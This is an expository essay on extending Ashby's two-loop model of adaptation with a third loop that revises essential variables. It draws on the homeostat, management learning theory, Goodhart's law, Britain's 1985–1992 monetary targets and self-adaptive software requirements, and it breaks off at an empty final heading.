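# Adding a third feedback loop that revises a system's essential variables

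## Ashby's two feedback loops and what a third would change

A system has feedback when its actions change its surroundings and those changes act back on it. In a house with a thermostat, a cold room switches the heater on, the heater warms the room, and the warm room switches the heater off. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. He used two feedback loops to explain how an animal comes to behave in ways that keep it alive. The first runs between the animal and its surroundings from moment to moment. The second changes how the animal reacts, but only when some quantity that matters for survival, such as body temperature, goes outside its limits. Ashby called such quantities essential variables.

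Both loops take the essential variables as given. A proposed third loop would change which variables count as essential, or the limits on them, when the old ones stop making sense or when nothing the system does can satisfy them. Much of the difficulty is in letting the system replace a wrong target, which it might otherwise keep for as long as it lasts, without removing every constraint on its choice of targets, since it could then drift from one to another.

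### The kitten and the fire

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) returned repeatedly to the example of a kitten learning how to behave around a fire. When it first meets a fire, the kitten may spit at it, dab at it with a paw, stalk it, or walk almost into it. As an adult cat, it sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. Ashby asked what mechanism could produce this change. He ruled out purpose as an explanation, and he ruled out genes as a detailed blueprint because humans were then estimated to have about 50,000 genes and 10 billion neurons.

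The kitten already has the first loop. Heat from the fire acts on its skin, its muscles move, and the movement changes how much heat reaches the skin. But a feedback loop isn't always a good one. A kitten with the wrong connections walks into the fire, just as a thermostat with one component reversed heats a bath that is already too hot.

Ashby defined "good" in terms of essential variables. Systolic blood pressure is one, because a man soon dies if it drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from 4 inches to 1 has little effect. Blood glucose is another, and should stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. An experimenter can find such variables without any theory of life by displacing each one and watching whether the disturbance fades or grows until the animal is no longer the same kind of thing. The line between essential and other variables is blurred, and Ashby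 asked only for a rough order of importance. An animal survives if no essential variable goes outside its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits.

The second loop starts when the kitten gets burned. Its skin temperature has left the limits, and this changes something in the nervous system that determines how the kitten reacts to fires. Ashby supposed that this something behaves as a step-function, which stays constant for long stretches and then jumps, as a fuse does when the current gets high enough to blow it. After the jump, the kitten reacts to the fire in a new way. The jumps aren't directed toward any goal, so the new reaction may be no better than the last. If it also ends in a burn, there is another jump. The jumps stop once the kitten reacts in a way that keeps its skin temperature within the limits. Ashby called a system that works like this ultrastable.

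In the book's second edition (1960), quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, Ashby described the second feedback as "working intermittently and at a much slower order of speed" than the first. The kitten makes many small movements under one setting before the setting changes.

Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks how an essential variable can leave its bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby partly answered this in the 1952 text by requiring the values that trigger a jump to lie inside the lethal limits, so that the kitten changes its behaviour at a painful temperature rather than a fatal one. An animal therefore has an inner set of limits that triggers change and an outer set at which it dies. This answer is less useful for a machine or a firm, which often has no outer limit. A cold room does not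 destroy its thermostat, for example. In such cases "essential" can only mean that somebody, or something, has decided that the variable matters, which leaves more room for the decision to be wrong.

### The scheme in symbols

Write *x* for the state of the whole system at one instant, meaning the values of all the variables of the animal and its surroundings: the distance from the fire, the skin temperature, the position of each limb. Write *s* for the parameters, the settings that fix how the animal reacts. While *s* stays constant, the state moves by a constant rule,

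d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *s*).

Let *E* be the set of essential variables *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, each of which one can read off from *x*, and let *B* be the set of their bounds, a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ for each. The system is in bounds when *l*ᵢ ≤ *e*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *u*ᵢ for every *i*. The loops then differ in what they change:

- The first loop changes *x*, while *s*, *E* and *B* stay put.
- The second loop changes *s* when some essential variable leaves its bounds, and otherwise leaves *s* alone.
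- A third loop would change *E* or *B*.

(Strictly, in an animal the trigger for the second loop sits a little inside the lethal limits, for the reason just given. This matters a good deal to the kitten, but not to the count of loops.)

Ashby's central claim is that the second loop can stop only at a value of *s* under which the state, starting from its current position, never again crosses the limits. Under any other value, the state eventually crosses a limit and *s* jumps again. No part of the mechanism needs information about which settings are good.

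Relaxation changes only *B*, widening one of the intervals and keeping the variable. For example, a firm might accept a profit margin of 3 per cent where it used to insist on 5. Replacement drops one *e*ᵢ from *E* and adopts a different variable, as when a firm stops steering by margin and steers by the number of returning customers instead.

### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to check the reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deflection. Each incoming current passed through components that set its direction and strength. In each unit, a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, selected some of these components, so the four switches together offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby filled the positions with values from a published table of random numbers so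 that the designer's ingenuity could not influence them. When a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and that unit's switch began to step.

In the notation above, *x* and *E* are both the four deflections, *s* is the four switch positions, and *B* sets a limit of about 45 degrees on either side of centre.

The simplest trial used one unit connected back to itself. Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnet ran away past the limit, and the first new switch position happened to return it to the centre. After a second reversal, three positions failed before the fourth worked. With two units, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and the switch stepped until it reached a setting that reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which cancelled out his change.

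A later test is more interesting because it used a complication that nobody had considered when building the machine. Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, the switches stepped, and it settled again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new setting depended on the fibre. The second loop finds a setting that works in the conditions present during the search, but it may not work in others.

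Comparing an ordinary automatic pilot with a homeostat shows what the second loop adds. The automatic pilot corrects a roll when it is connected to the ailerons correctly, but if the connection is reversed, it increases the roll and keeps doing so. A homeostat fitted with a gyroscope and connected the same way would increase the roll only until the deviation reached the limit. Its switches would then step through settings until one brought the plane level.

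### Where the essential variables come from

Ashby built the 45-degree limit into the homeostat's relay, and the machine could step through all 390,625 settings without changing it. He also chose the magnets' deflections, rather than, say, the temperature of the valves, as the variables to keep within bounds, and stepping can't change that choice either.

In animals, heredity determines which variables are essential. Ashby wrote in section 3/14 of the book that specifying the species also specifies its essential variables and their limits. Section 9/9 lists six things that the genes must supply for an egg to grow into an ultrastable animal, including the essential variables and the right relation between the trigger values and the limits. Section 9/10 sketches how natural selection could have produced this arrangement. A mutation that produced a single step-function, which jumped before the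 animal reached its limits, might slightly improve the odds of survival, and further mutations could build on it.

The 1960 edition keeps this division of labour. In its closing summary, which the notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* reproduces, selection produces the gene-pattern, the gene-pattern provides the mechanism, and the mechanism does the adapting. Natural selection could be called a third loop of a sort, since it revises *E* and *B*. But it does this across generations, by eliminating the animals that had them wrong, and no single animal revises its own *E* and *B*.

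In machines, the designer chooses the essential variables, as heredity does in animals, but with more freedom. Di Paolo described robots that approach a light and treat the activity of their own artificial neurons as the essential variables, although this activity has nothing to do with survival. When a neuron's activity goes too high or too low, its connections start to change. Swapping the left and right sensors makes such a robot lose its way and become internally unstable. Its connections then change, and it eventually approaches the light again. This recovery works because artificial evolution had selected robots that were both good at reaching the light and internally stable, which linked the two traits. As long as that link holds, the second loop also restores the robot's ability to reach the light when it restores stability.

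Ashby considered changes of goal in section 9/8, "The control of aim". Suppose an ultrastable system acts on some outside quantity *a* and receives back the signal 5*a* − 20. If the signal must stay between 0 and 10, the system will settle only where *a* lies between 4 and 6. If the signal becomes 5*a* + 5 and the bounds stay the same, it will settle only where *a* lies between −1 and 1. Moving the bounds has a similar effect. A hormone might switch a mammal between two goals in this way, however complicated the behaviour under each. In these examples, an operator or a gland that evolved for the purpose changes the aim from outside the two loops, regardless of the system's own successes and failures. A third loop would change the aim in response to those successes and failures.

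A system can also change its behavior without changing its aim. Ashby once trained the homeostat by pushing the third magnet past its limit whenever the second magnet moved the same way as the first. After two such punishments, the machine settled into a state where the second magnet moved the opposite way. Similarly, a dog that stays off the chairs because jumping on them hurts has changed its *s* but not its *E*.

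The second loop cannot correct *E* or the trigger values when they are wrong. In section 11/1, Ashby gave the example of a seven-year-old girl who was insensitive to pain. As a small child she crawled over seaside rocks until the skin had come off her hands and knees, and her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning unconcernedly against the hot stove. Her injuries produced no signal that could change her behaviour, as they would have in another child.

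### Why other writers count the loops differently

Despite its name, the "double-loop learning" of management theory is closer to the third loop than to Ashby's second. The term comes from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who wrote about learning in organisations from the 1970s on. Their account, as the infed article *Chris Argyris* describes it, starts from "governing variables", the dimensions that people try to keep within acceptable limits. This is very nearly Ashby's definition of an essential variable, applied to a manager's aims rather than to blood glucose. In single-loop learning, people respond to a problem by looking for another strategy that respects the same governing variables. In double-loop learning, they question the governing variables and perhaps change them.

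Single-loop learning covers the first two loops in the scheme above. Argyris and Schön's example is a thermostat turning the heat on and off, which involves only the first loop. They also count a change of strategy under the same aims as single-loop learning, but that is a change of *s*, which involves the second loop.

| What changes | In Ashby's scheme | In Argyris and Schön's |
|---|---|---|
| The state *x* | First loop | Single-loop learning |
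| The parameters *s* | Second loop | Single-loop learning |
| The essential variables *E* or bounds *B* | No loop: heredity or the designer sets them | Double-loop learning |

Double-loop learning does not fit Ashby's scheme perfectly. In 1978 Argyris and Schön described it as modifying an organisation's "norms, policies and objectives", but a policy is often only a way of reacting, which would make it part of *s*. Their governing variables also include values such as "win, do not lose", which Ashby would not have accepted as variables because a pointer on a dial could not show them.

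Calling a third loop "triple-loop learning" would cause a great deal of confusion, although the name seems to fit. Tosey, Visser and Saunders (2012), in *The origins and conceptualisations of 'triple-loop' learning*, found that the term does not occur in Argyris and Schön's published work, and that the writers who do use it give it several incompatible meanings. The wider literature on levels of learning is also inconsistent. Visser, Chiva and Tosey (2018), in *Levels of learning*, tabulated twenty schemes published since 1963. Nine of them have an entry in the highest column, under seven different names. "Deutero-learning" is level two in the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's scheme and level three in Argyris and Schön's 1978 scheme.

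This literature offers a designer mostly a concept. Visser and colleagues called the field rich in conceptualisations and rather poor in empirical research. Auqui and Furlan (2023), in *Revitalizing double‐loop learning in organizational contexts*, reviewed 128 studies from 1974 to 2021 and judged that double-loop learning, though widely cited, has influenced research and practice only superficially, partly because it is difficult to carry out. Argyris held that nearly everyone he studied had habits of mind that inhibit it, such as controlling the situation alone and avoiding embarrassment. That finding deserves some caution because, as *Chris Argyris* notes, Argyris and his associates did most of the research behind it. Still, both the finding and the later review suggest that people who are able to question their aims seldom do so when much is at stake.

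A sceptic could object that the number of loops depends only on which variables an observer lists. Ashby himself pointed out that an observer who lists every variable, including the step-functions, sees an ultrastable system follow a single permanent rule, as an ordinary stable system does. The second loop appears only to an observer who watches *x* and leaves out *s*. One can treat a third loop the same way, by combining *x*, *s*, *E* and *B* into one state with one unchanging rule. In a 1962 paper, which *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises, Ashby took this argument further and concluded that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself.

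The objection is correct but incomplete, because the loops differ in how they stop. The second loop stops when *E* is within *B*. A third loop cannot rely on that test, because it changes *E* and *B* themselves. With no other test, it could pass by widening every bound until any state was acceptable. It needs a further standard, and where that standard could come from is a large, separate question.

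### When a third loop would have work to do

The second loop cannot fix two kinds of trouble. In one, no available setting keeps the essential variables in bounds, so *x* eventually leaves *B* for every *s* the system can reach. A homeostat in this position would keep stepping through its settings until it lost power. Ashby mostly sets this case aside by assuming that the system has so many settings that running out can be ignored. The zoologist H. S. Jennings, whom Ashby quotes at length, was more careful. Jennings had watched *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, respond to a stream of irritating carmine grains by bending aside, then reversing its cilia, then contracting into its tube, and finally breaking loose and swimming off. His general conclusion was that such changes of behaviour will eventually bring relief, "provided such a condition exists".

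If no behavior keeps the essential variables within their bounds *B*, the bounds must be relaxed or the system fails. Relaxing them works only for some systems. No revision of *B* will make a blood pressure of 30 survivable, but a bound that a designer or a board of directors chose may have been too tight from the start.

The other problem is that a variable can stay within its bounds while the thing it used to indicate goes wrong. An animal spits out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but goes on chewing and swallowing a tasteless poison. Ashby presented this as a fault in where the trigger values are placed. One can equally say that the variable, taste, tracked danger well enough in the environment where it evolved but does not track it in this meal.

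Geoghegan and Pangaro (2008), in *Design for a self-regenerating organization*, saw the same problem in companies. They argued that a company's essential variables are its "shared truths", which are held in the language its people use, and that a company cannot detect an error its language has no words for. Their example is a firm that understands productivity as a lower cost per unit of work, in an economy where, as they see it, wealth now comes from lowering the cost of reducing uncertainty. Such a firm may look healthy by its own measures until quite late. The paper, which they compared to a legal brief, makes a plausible case from experience (Geoghegan had spent decades at Du Pont and Pangaro some years at Sun Microsystems) but does not measure anything. If they are right, such a firm would need to replace its essential variable, because relaxing the limits on the wrong one would not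 help.

The second loop's behavior seldom shows clearly whether a variable has lost its meaning or cannot be held in bounds. In the clearest cases, a variable that has lost its meaning may never start the second loop, because all its readings are in bounds. If nothing can hold the variable in bounds, the loop keeps searching indefinitely. But a variable that has lost its meaning can also raise false alarms and set off a long, unnecessary search. And after a thousand failed settings, a homeostat's record looks the same whether the next setting would have worked or none of the 390,625 would.

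## Telling a bad variable from an unfinished search

When the second loop keeps failing, somebody has to work out why before revising the essential variables. The search may not yet have reached a setting that keeps the variables within their bounds, or no such setting may exist. A variable may also no longer track what it stood for, even though the system can hold it within bounds.

| What is wrong | Sign | Response |
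|---|---|---|
| The search is unfinished | Untried settings remain, and nothing rules them out | Keep searching and leave *E* and *B* alone |
| No setting can work | Every setting has failed, or a model proves that every one must fail | Relax a bound, drop a conflicting variable, or give the system new settings |
| The variable has lost its meaning | Its readings disagree with other signs of what it stood for | Replace it |

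### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that a share *p* of all settings would work, and that each trial picks a setting at random, independently of the earlier trials. The chance that *n* trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the share at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* above about 30 this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *A Look at the Rule of Three* discusses its derivation and how well it holds in small samples. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon with 300 such operations can rule out only complication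 rates above about 1 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the homeostat, although the rare event there is a success rather than a disaster.

So after 300 failures, up to 1 per cent of the homeostat's 390,625 settings, or about 3,900, could still work. After 1,000 failures, nearly 1,200 still could. Random search is also a slow way to show that no setting works, because it tries some settings more than once. Lowering the limit to a single setting takes about 1.17 million failures, three times the number of settings. A search that never repeated a setting would need about 371,000 for the same confidence.

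Even these figures are too favorable to the homeostat, because its trials aren't independent. Ashby's switches step through their positions in order. When only one of them steps, the new setting shares three of its four positions with the old one. If all four happened to step together every time, they would run through 25 combinations and start again, so 300 failures would be the same 25 failures repeated twelve times.

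How much a failure proves also depends on how common working settings are expected to be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who have seen no events should combine that fact with whatever else they know, rather than rely on the 95 per cent limit alone. Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that no setting works and that one in a thousand does. After 300 failures, the probability that no setting works rises only from 50 to 57 per cent. If the alternative were that one in ten works, the same 300 failures would make it all but certain that none does.

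### Showing that nothing can work

If a machine has a finite number of settings, trying them all would distinguish a bad variable from an unfinished search. At ten seconds a setting, this would take the homeostat about 45 days. Conditions would have to stay the same throughout, since a setting that fails today might work after somebody joins two of the magnets. The test is impossible for a system with a continuous dial or a government choosing among policies, because neither has a complete list of options to try.

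A short calculation from a model can sometimes show whether an essential variable is bad or the search is unfinished. Suppose one system receives both signals from Ashby's discussion of aim, 5*a* − 20 and 5*a* + 5, and must keep each between 0 and 10. The first requires *a* to be between 4 and 6 and the second requires it to be between −1 and 1, so no behaviour can succeed, however long the system searches. The same algebra shows how far a limit would have to move. Lowering the first signal's lower limit from 0 to −15 would make *a* = 1 acceptable, and raising the second signal's upper limit from 10 to 25 would make *a* = 4 acceptable.

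In this example, the system can easily hold either variable on its own but can't hold both at once. A designer who finds that a system can't hold a variable should therefore ask what else it is trying to hold at the same time.

Models can also show that success is possible. Ashby noted that a single homeostat unit connected back to itself becomes stable at the first switch position that makes the feedback negative. Someone could read the 25 values off the switch and know whether any of them would work without running the machine. A proof of either kind can be trusted only as far as its equations describe the real system accurately.

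When nobody can relax the bound, as with blood pressure, the remaining option is to add settings. For example, a doctor gives fluids or a drug, which the patient's body could not supply by rearranging its own reactions.

### Goodhart's law and how to test a measure

The best-known account of how a variable loses its meaning comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it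 for control purposes". In a later account, *Goodhart's law*, he called this a throwaway line based on limited observation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in separating four ways a measure can fail to track a goal. In the regressional kind, the measure is only loosely related to the goal to begin with, as when a basketball team picks players on height alone. In the extremal kind, pressure on the measure moves it outside the range where anyone had observed its relationship to the goal. In the causal kind, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the measure doesn't change the goal. In the adversarial kind, people who benefit from a good reading deliberately produce one.

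El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that a long tail of very large gaps makes harm more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that not every measure goes bad. It concludes that a measure needs testing under the pressures it will have to guide, because a correlation in past data doesn't show what will happen when somebody maximises the measure.

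Comparing a variable with other signs of what it stands for tests whether it has lost its meaning. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns language models that reason about law, measures this as the correlation between the proxy and the true score over a moving window of recent cases. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. However, the correlation can also fall when the link is sound, if the true score hardly changes during the window. And if the true quantity were quick and easy to measure, the system would use it as the variable, so in practice the comparison has to rely on late or partial evidence.

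An average can also hide a bad variable. *PROXIMA* (2026) deals with online experiments in which companies use a fast measure, such as clicks, in place of a slow one, such as satisfaction. The fast measure can track the slow one well across all users and still give the wrong signal for some groups.

Some software monitors already separate poor performance from failed design assumptions. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, use a simulated ambulance dispatch system as their example. One requirement is that ambulances arrive within 10 minutes 60 per cent of the time. Another is that the design's assumption of working communication networks holds 99 per cent of the time. If ambulances are late while the networks are up, it makes sense to look for better settings first. But neither check would reveal that arrival times had stopped reflecting how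 well patients did; somebody would have to compare arrival times with outcomes.

### Britain's monetary targets

Between 1985 and 1992, the British government gave up one target because the target no longer meant much, and another because the government could not hold it. The officials did not think in Ashby's terms. Reading the episode through his scheme illustrates his theory but doesn't test it.

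Britain began to set targets for broad money in 1976. The measure for most of the next decade was £M3, which consisted mainly of the private sector's sterling bank deposits. The government targeted money only as a means of lowering inflation, because it believed that money growth had a fairly predictable relationship with growth in national spending and income. Bank of England economists had estimated such relationships around 1970 and judged them a useful guide for policy, but an early warning came in 1972 and 1973, when money grew much faster than their equations implied. Hacche soon re-examined the equations for the Bank in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

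Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's Governor, reviewed the record in a lecture on 22 October 1986, which the Bank published as *Financial change and broad money*. The government had met only two of the last six annual targets for £M3, and one of those only after raising the range in the 1982 Budget. Raising the range was a relaxation in the scheme above, and relaxing a target after a miss risks letting targets sink towards performance. Despite the missed targets, inflation had fallen from a peak of over 20 per cent to around 3 per cent.

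Velocity, the ratio of national income to the stock of money, had risen fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, apart from an interruption in 1971–73, but since 1980 it had fallen by an average of 4 per cent a year. When velocity falls at that rate, money growth of 12 per cent goes with income growth of only about 8 per cent. Setting the target range 4 points higher would have compensated for a steady fall, but the fall in £M3's velocity was accelerating, and the Governor could not say how much of the extra money was harmless.

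The causes he gave were mostly unrelated to the target. The government had removed exchange controls in 1979 and direct controls on bank lending in 1980. Banks then competed hard for mortgages and paid interest on more of their deposits, so people and firms had good reasons to borrow more and hold more money. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't fully explain the British case, because changes around a variable can make it lose its meaning even when no one is trying to control it. The breakdown was also uneven, much as *PROXIMA* would suggest. Households' bank deposits had grown no faster than their incomes, and the whole fall in £M3's velocity came from companies and non-bank financial institutions.

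The Treasury had already compared £M3 with other indicators. According to a government answer in Hansard, the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, explained on 17 October 1985 that forcing £M3 back into its range would mean tightening policy in a way the other indicators did not justify. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1985) described this as the "effective suspension" of the target. That December, in *Monetary Policy in the 1986 MTFS*, a minute to the Chancellor, Middleton (1985) asked what target, "if any", to set for broad money in the coming year. The government tried one more, and £M3 was soon above the new, higher range. A 1986 Treasury briefing in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation listed narrow money (mostly notes and coins), the exchange rate and real interest rates as indicators that pointed the other way. In his Budget statement of 17 March 1987 (Hansard,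 1987), Lawson dropped the explicit target for broad money but promised to keep taking broad money into account.

It is disputable whether £M3 had lost its meaning. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, found a stable relationship from 1964 to 1985 after adding the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts to the equation. When fitted only to data up to 1980, the equation also forecast the next twenty quarters well. If Taylor was right, £M3 needed correcting more than replacing. But the correction depended on knowing which of many financial changes mattered, and the officials setting targets in the early 1980s did not know this.

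The exchange rate was the next variable. Britain began to shadow the German mark in 1987 because it was looking for a way to hold inflation down. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* recounts that sterling joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), in which European governments kept their currencies within agreed bands, on 8 October 1990. The central rate was 2.95 marks to the pound, and the floor was 2.7780, about 6 per cent lower (Chote, *Bank has plenty of firepower to defend pound*).

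For eighteen months this worked well, and the government cut interest rates from 15 to 10 per cent. Then the cost of German reunification kept German interest rates high while Britain's economy needed lower ones. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992) reports that on 16 September 1992 sterling fell to its floor despite very heavy buying. At 11 a.m. the authorities raised their minimum lending rate to 12 per cent, and at 2.15 p.m. they announced a rise to 15 per cent for the next day. Neither rise lifted the pound off its floor. Just after 7.30 that evening the Chancellor, by then Norman Lamont, suspended sterling's membership.

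The Bank also considered relaxation, in this case a lower band. It judged this unrealistic because nobody could tell which rate would last, with a French referendum on European monetary union four days away.

Two failed interest-rate rises in a day would prove very little by themselves. The way currency markets work was better evidence. Traders expected any high rate to be short-lived because it did so much damage to the domestic economy, so raising it further did not persuade them to hold pounds. Some of this was foreseeable. OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023) quotes a warning in a Treasury paper of November 1985 that if sterling came under pressure in the ERM, intervention "would be of very limited use". That warning covered only one instrument, not every possible policy. Sweden, which was not in the ERM but tied its currency to others, raised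 one of its central bank's lending rates to 500 per cent on the same 16 September and held on for another two months. Britain's band was impossible to keep only because interest rates also had to stay at a level that its government and homeowners could bear, just as no value of *a* can satisfy the two signals together.

On 8 October 1992 Lamont set out a replacement in a letter to a parliamentary committee, excerpted in The Independent's *Edited highlights from the Chancellor's letter* (1992). The new target variable was inflation itself rather than a stand-in for it, measured by retail prices excluding mortgage interest payments, with bounds of 1 and 4 per cent and a long-term aim of 2 per cent or less. Leaving out mortgage interest made sense because raising interest rates to reduce inflation would otherwise have increased the measured figure at first. Money growth, the exchange rate and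 house prices stayed on as indicators because the government still needed them to judge where inflation was heading. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (1993), the first of a regular series that Lamont had asked for, confirms the range and the index.

### The costs of revising too soon and too late

By September 1992 the government had defended the pound for too long. *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered*, a Treasury paper released in 2005, put the loss from that defense at £3.3 billion. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* reports that the government spent $22 billion of reserves and had a net loss of around $4.91 billion, about the same as the Treasury's estimate. These figures leave out the months when British interest rates stayed higher than the economy needed.

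The harm from revising too soon is harder to measure. In the 1986 lecture, Leigh-Pemberton said that a simple public rule disciplines the authorities and lets everyone else know what to expect of them. If the authorities keep adjusting it, people take each change as a sign of weak resolve, even when there is a good reason for it. In a commentary published in Budd, Congdon and Brittan, the economist Tim Congdon went further and argued that money growth had remained the best predictor of inflation. On that view, the government discarded a working instrument in the mid-1980s and then made the mistake worse. Officials also had a motive to find fault with a target they kept missing, so dissent like Congdon's and Taylor's deserves some weight.

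Let *q* be the probability that the present variable is hopeless, *L* the loss from keeping a hopeless variable, and *S* the loss from dropping a sound one. Roughly, revising now is better than never revising if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*S*. In the earlier example, *q* reached 57 per cent after 300 failures, so revising is better if *L* is more than about three-quarters of *S*. For the limits on a kitten's skin temperature, *S* includes serious injury, so hardly any number of failures would justify widening them. For a money target, the two losses may be similar, and moderate evidence could be enough. Waiting for more evidence is another option, but the loss from waiting depends on the case. Another failed setting takes a homeostat a few seconds, whereas the Bank of England was spending its reserves for as long as it defended the pound.

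## Revising variables by rules written in advance

A machine can change a target by following a written rule, once somebody has decided when the target should change and what should replace it. Software engineers and researchers on multi-agent systems built several prototypes that do this, mostly between 2009 and 2022. These are probably the most fully engineered versions of a third loop. In software, a requirement states what a program must achieve, such as ambulances arriving within 8 minutes at least 75 per cent of the time. It names a variable and sets a limit on it, much as Ashby's scheme sets bounds on an essential variable.

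### Requirements that change other requirements

Souza, Lapouchnian and Mylopoulos, in *(Requirement) Evolution Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (2012), proposed a class of instructions called evolution requirements. In their standard example, if a requirement R fails more than N times in a week, the system replaces it with a less demanding version, R⁻. Other evolution requirements tighten a target the system already meets, or drop a requirement after a set date.

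The mechanism has five steps:

1. The working program keeps a log, and a monitor reads the log to find out which requirements have succeeded or failed.
2. A separate adaptation program opens a file, called a session, on the failing requirement and adds each new result to it.
3. It checks whether the problem is over. In the simplest case, this means that the latest result was a success.
4. If the problem is not over, it goes down a list of responses in an order that the designers fixed, and takes the first one whose conditions hold. A condition might be "at most once a year".
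5. It sends the matching instructions to the working program. If no response on the list is allowed, it shuts the task down as gracefully as it can.

The responses include trying again, warning a person, and reconfiguration, which means choosing new parameter values or a different way of doing the same job. Reconfiguration is Ashby's second loop. The responses can also include relaxation and replacement, which belong to the third loop. A designer can apply either to the current case alone or to all future cases.

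A cautious designer would try every reconfiguration before changing a requirement, since a failure may only mean that the search for settings is unfinished. The mechanism allows that order but doesn't require it. *Requirements-Driven Software Evolution*, the longer account of the work by Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, lists responses for sixteen monitored conditions in an ambulance dispatch system. For ten of them, the only response is reconfiguration. Three lists include a change to a requirement, and two of those also include reconfiguration, as the last response.

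There is a practical argument for revising first. If ambulances have been getting slower for two months, waiting another month costs little, and the trend may reverse by itself. Calling in a manager is less risky but expensive. Souza and colleagues accepted that the right order depends on how much risk matters compared with cost, and that their method gave designers no way to work this out.

### The ambulance dispatcher

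The case study took its requirements from the failure of the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system. The official inquiry's 1993 report and later analyses listed faults such as floods of calls, slow responses and crews misusing the terminals in their vehicles. The researchers wrote requirements that would detect these faults, and ran the adaptation program against a simulation of the dispatcher.

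One simulated fault concerns registering an emergency call, which must never fail. After the first failure, the adaptation program copies the details already typed into a new form, waits five seconds and tries again. The second attempt also fails. The rules allow only one retry per session, so the program next switches off automatic detection of the caller's location, leaving the operator to type it in. Registration then succeeds and the session closes. The requirement is relaxed for that call only.

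Another condition is that the share of ambulances arriving within 8 minutes must not fall two months running. In the 2012 version, the first response, which can be used at most once a year, relaxes this to three months running, and the second warns the managers. If the share rises in the third month, the relaxed condition holds and the program counts the original problem as solved. With monthly figures of 84, 80, 76 and 77 per cent, the session would close with the service still 7 points below where it started. The longer version partly guards against this by also raising the minimum share from 75 to 80 per cent when it relaxes the trend condition, so a service stuck at 77 would set off another response.

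Souza and colleagues also timed the adaptation program on models with 100 to 1,000 elements and found that its running time grew in proportion to model size. These tests show that the rules run as written and fast enough, but they can't show that patients would be reached sooner, because the dispatcher was a simulation that acknowledged each instruction. The researchers did not claim that adaptation would have saved the London system, whose procurement and development had been poor in general.

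### Relaxing a requirement and restoring it

This invented example shows what a complete cycle needs. A clinic requires its staff to answer every patient's message within 2 hours. More than three late replies in a week count as a failure. After one failure, the system moves a second receptionist onto messages. After another failure the following week, it relaxes the limit to 4 hours. It restores the 2-hour limit after two weeks in a row with at most one reply taking longer than 2 hours.

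| Week | Limit in force | Replies over 2 hours | Replies over 4 hours | Change at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 2 hours | 6 | 1 | Second receptionist |
| 3 | 2 hours | 5 | 0 | Limit relaxed to 4 hours |
| 4 | 4 hours | 5 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 4 hours | 4 | 0 | None |
| 6 | 4 hours | 1 | 0 | None |
| 7 | 4 hours | 0 | 0 | Limit restored to 2 hours |

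Adding the second receptionist is a change of parameters, and raising the limit from 2 hours to 4 is a change of bounds. The rule for restoring the 2-hour limit has to count replies that take longer than 2 hours. If it counted replies over 4 hours instead, it would restore the 2-hour limit at the end of week 5, even though four replies that week had just missed that limit, and another week like that would be a failure. In the framework of Souza and colleagues, the instruction that switches off a monitored condition also stops the program from evaluating it, so the designer has to set up a separate count.

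The threshold for going back (one late reply) is stricter than the threshold for failing (more than three), so a clinic that hovers around three late replies doesn't keep switching between the two limits. The clinic should also put a time limit on the relaxation, say eight weeks, after which a manager has to review it. Otherwise, a busy clinic could stay at 4 hours for years without anybody having decided that it should.

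### Tolerance written in from the start

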